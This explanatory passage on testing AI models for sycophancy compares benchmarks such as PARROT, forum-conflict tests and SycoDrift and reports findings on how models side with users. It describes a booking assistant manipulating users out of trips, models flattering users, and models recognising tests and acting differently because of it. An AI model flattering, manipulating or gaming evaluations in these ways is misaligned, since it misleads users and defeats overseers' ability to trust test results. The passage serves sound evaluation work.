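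Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update that didn't show up in the metrics, which is a reason to let experts block a release. But they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, so there is also reason not to rely on experts alone. They can also miss subtle manipulation, as the AI filter did when Williams's booking assistant began talking users out of their trips.

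Developers can also test for sycophancy directly before a release. Several tests now exist, and they cover different things.

| Test | What the model faces | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| PARROT, by Celebi and colleagues | A supposed expert insisting on a wrong multiple-choice answer | Flattery and bad personal advice |
| Forum conflicts, used by Cheng and colleagues | People whom a Reddit forum judged to be in the wrong | Factual errors, and norms that differ from the forum's |
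| SycoDrift, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 3,298 messages about facts, morals, the user's work and other subjects | Pressure that builds up over a long conversation |

The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the writer in 51% of the forum conflicts, so this test can reveal a problem that a factual quiz would not. In Duffy's Syco-bench, which Celebi and colleagues cite, models' scores on different kinds of sycophancy were only weakly correlated (below 0.3), so a good result on one test is a poor guide to results on the others. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring such tests before release, because companies have little commercial reason to remove behaviour that users like.

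A model that follows its grader may also do well on a test because it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified a conflict between grader and user as a trap and sided with the user for that reason. Using the tests as a reward in training could make this worse by teaching the model what they measure. Williams and colleagues recommend also inspecting the model's answers in the kinds of conversations it was trained on, where behaviour aimed at a small group of users is more likely to appear.
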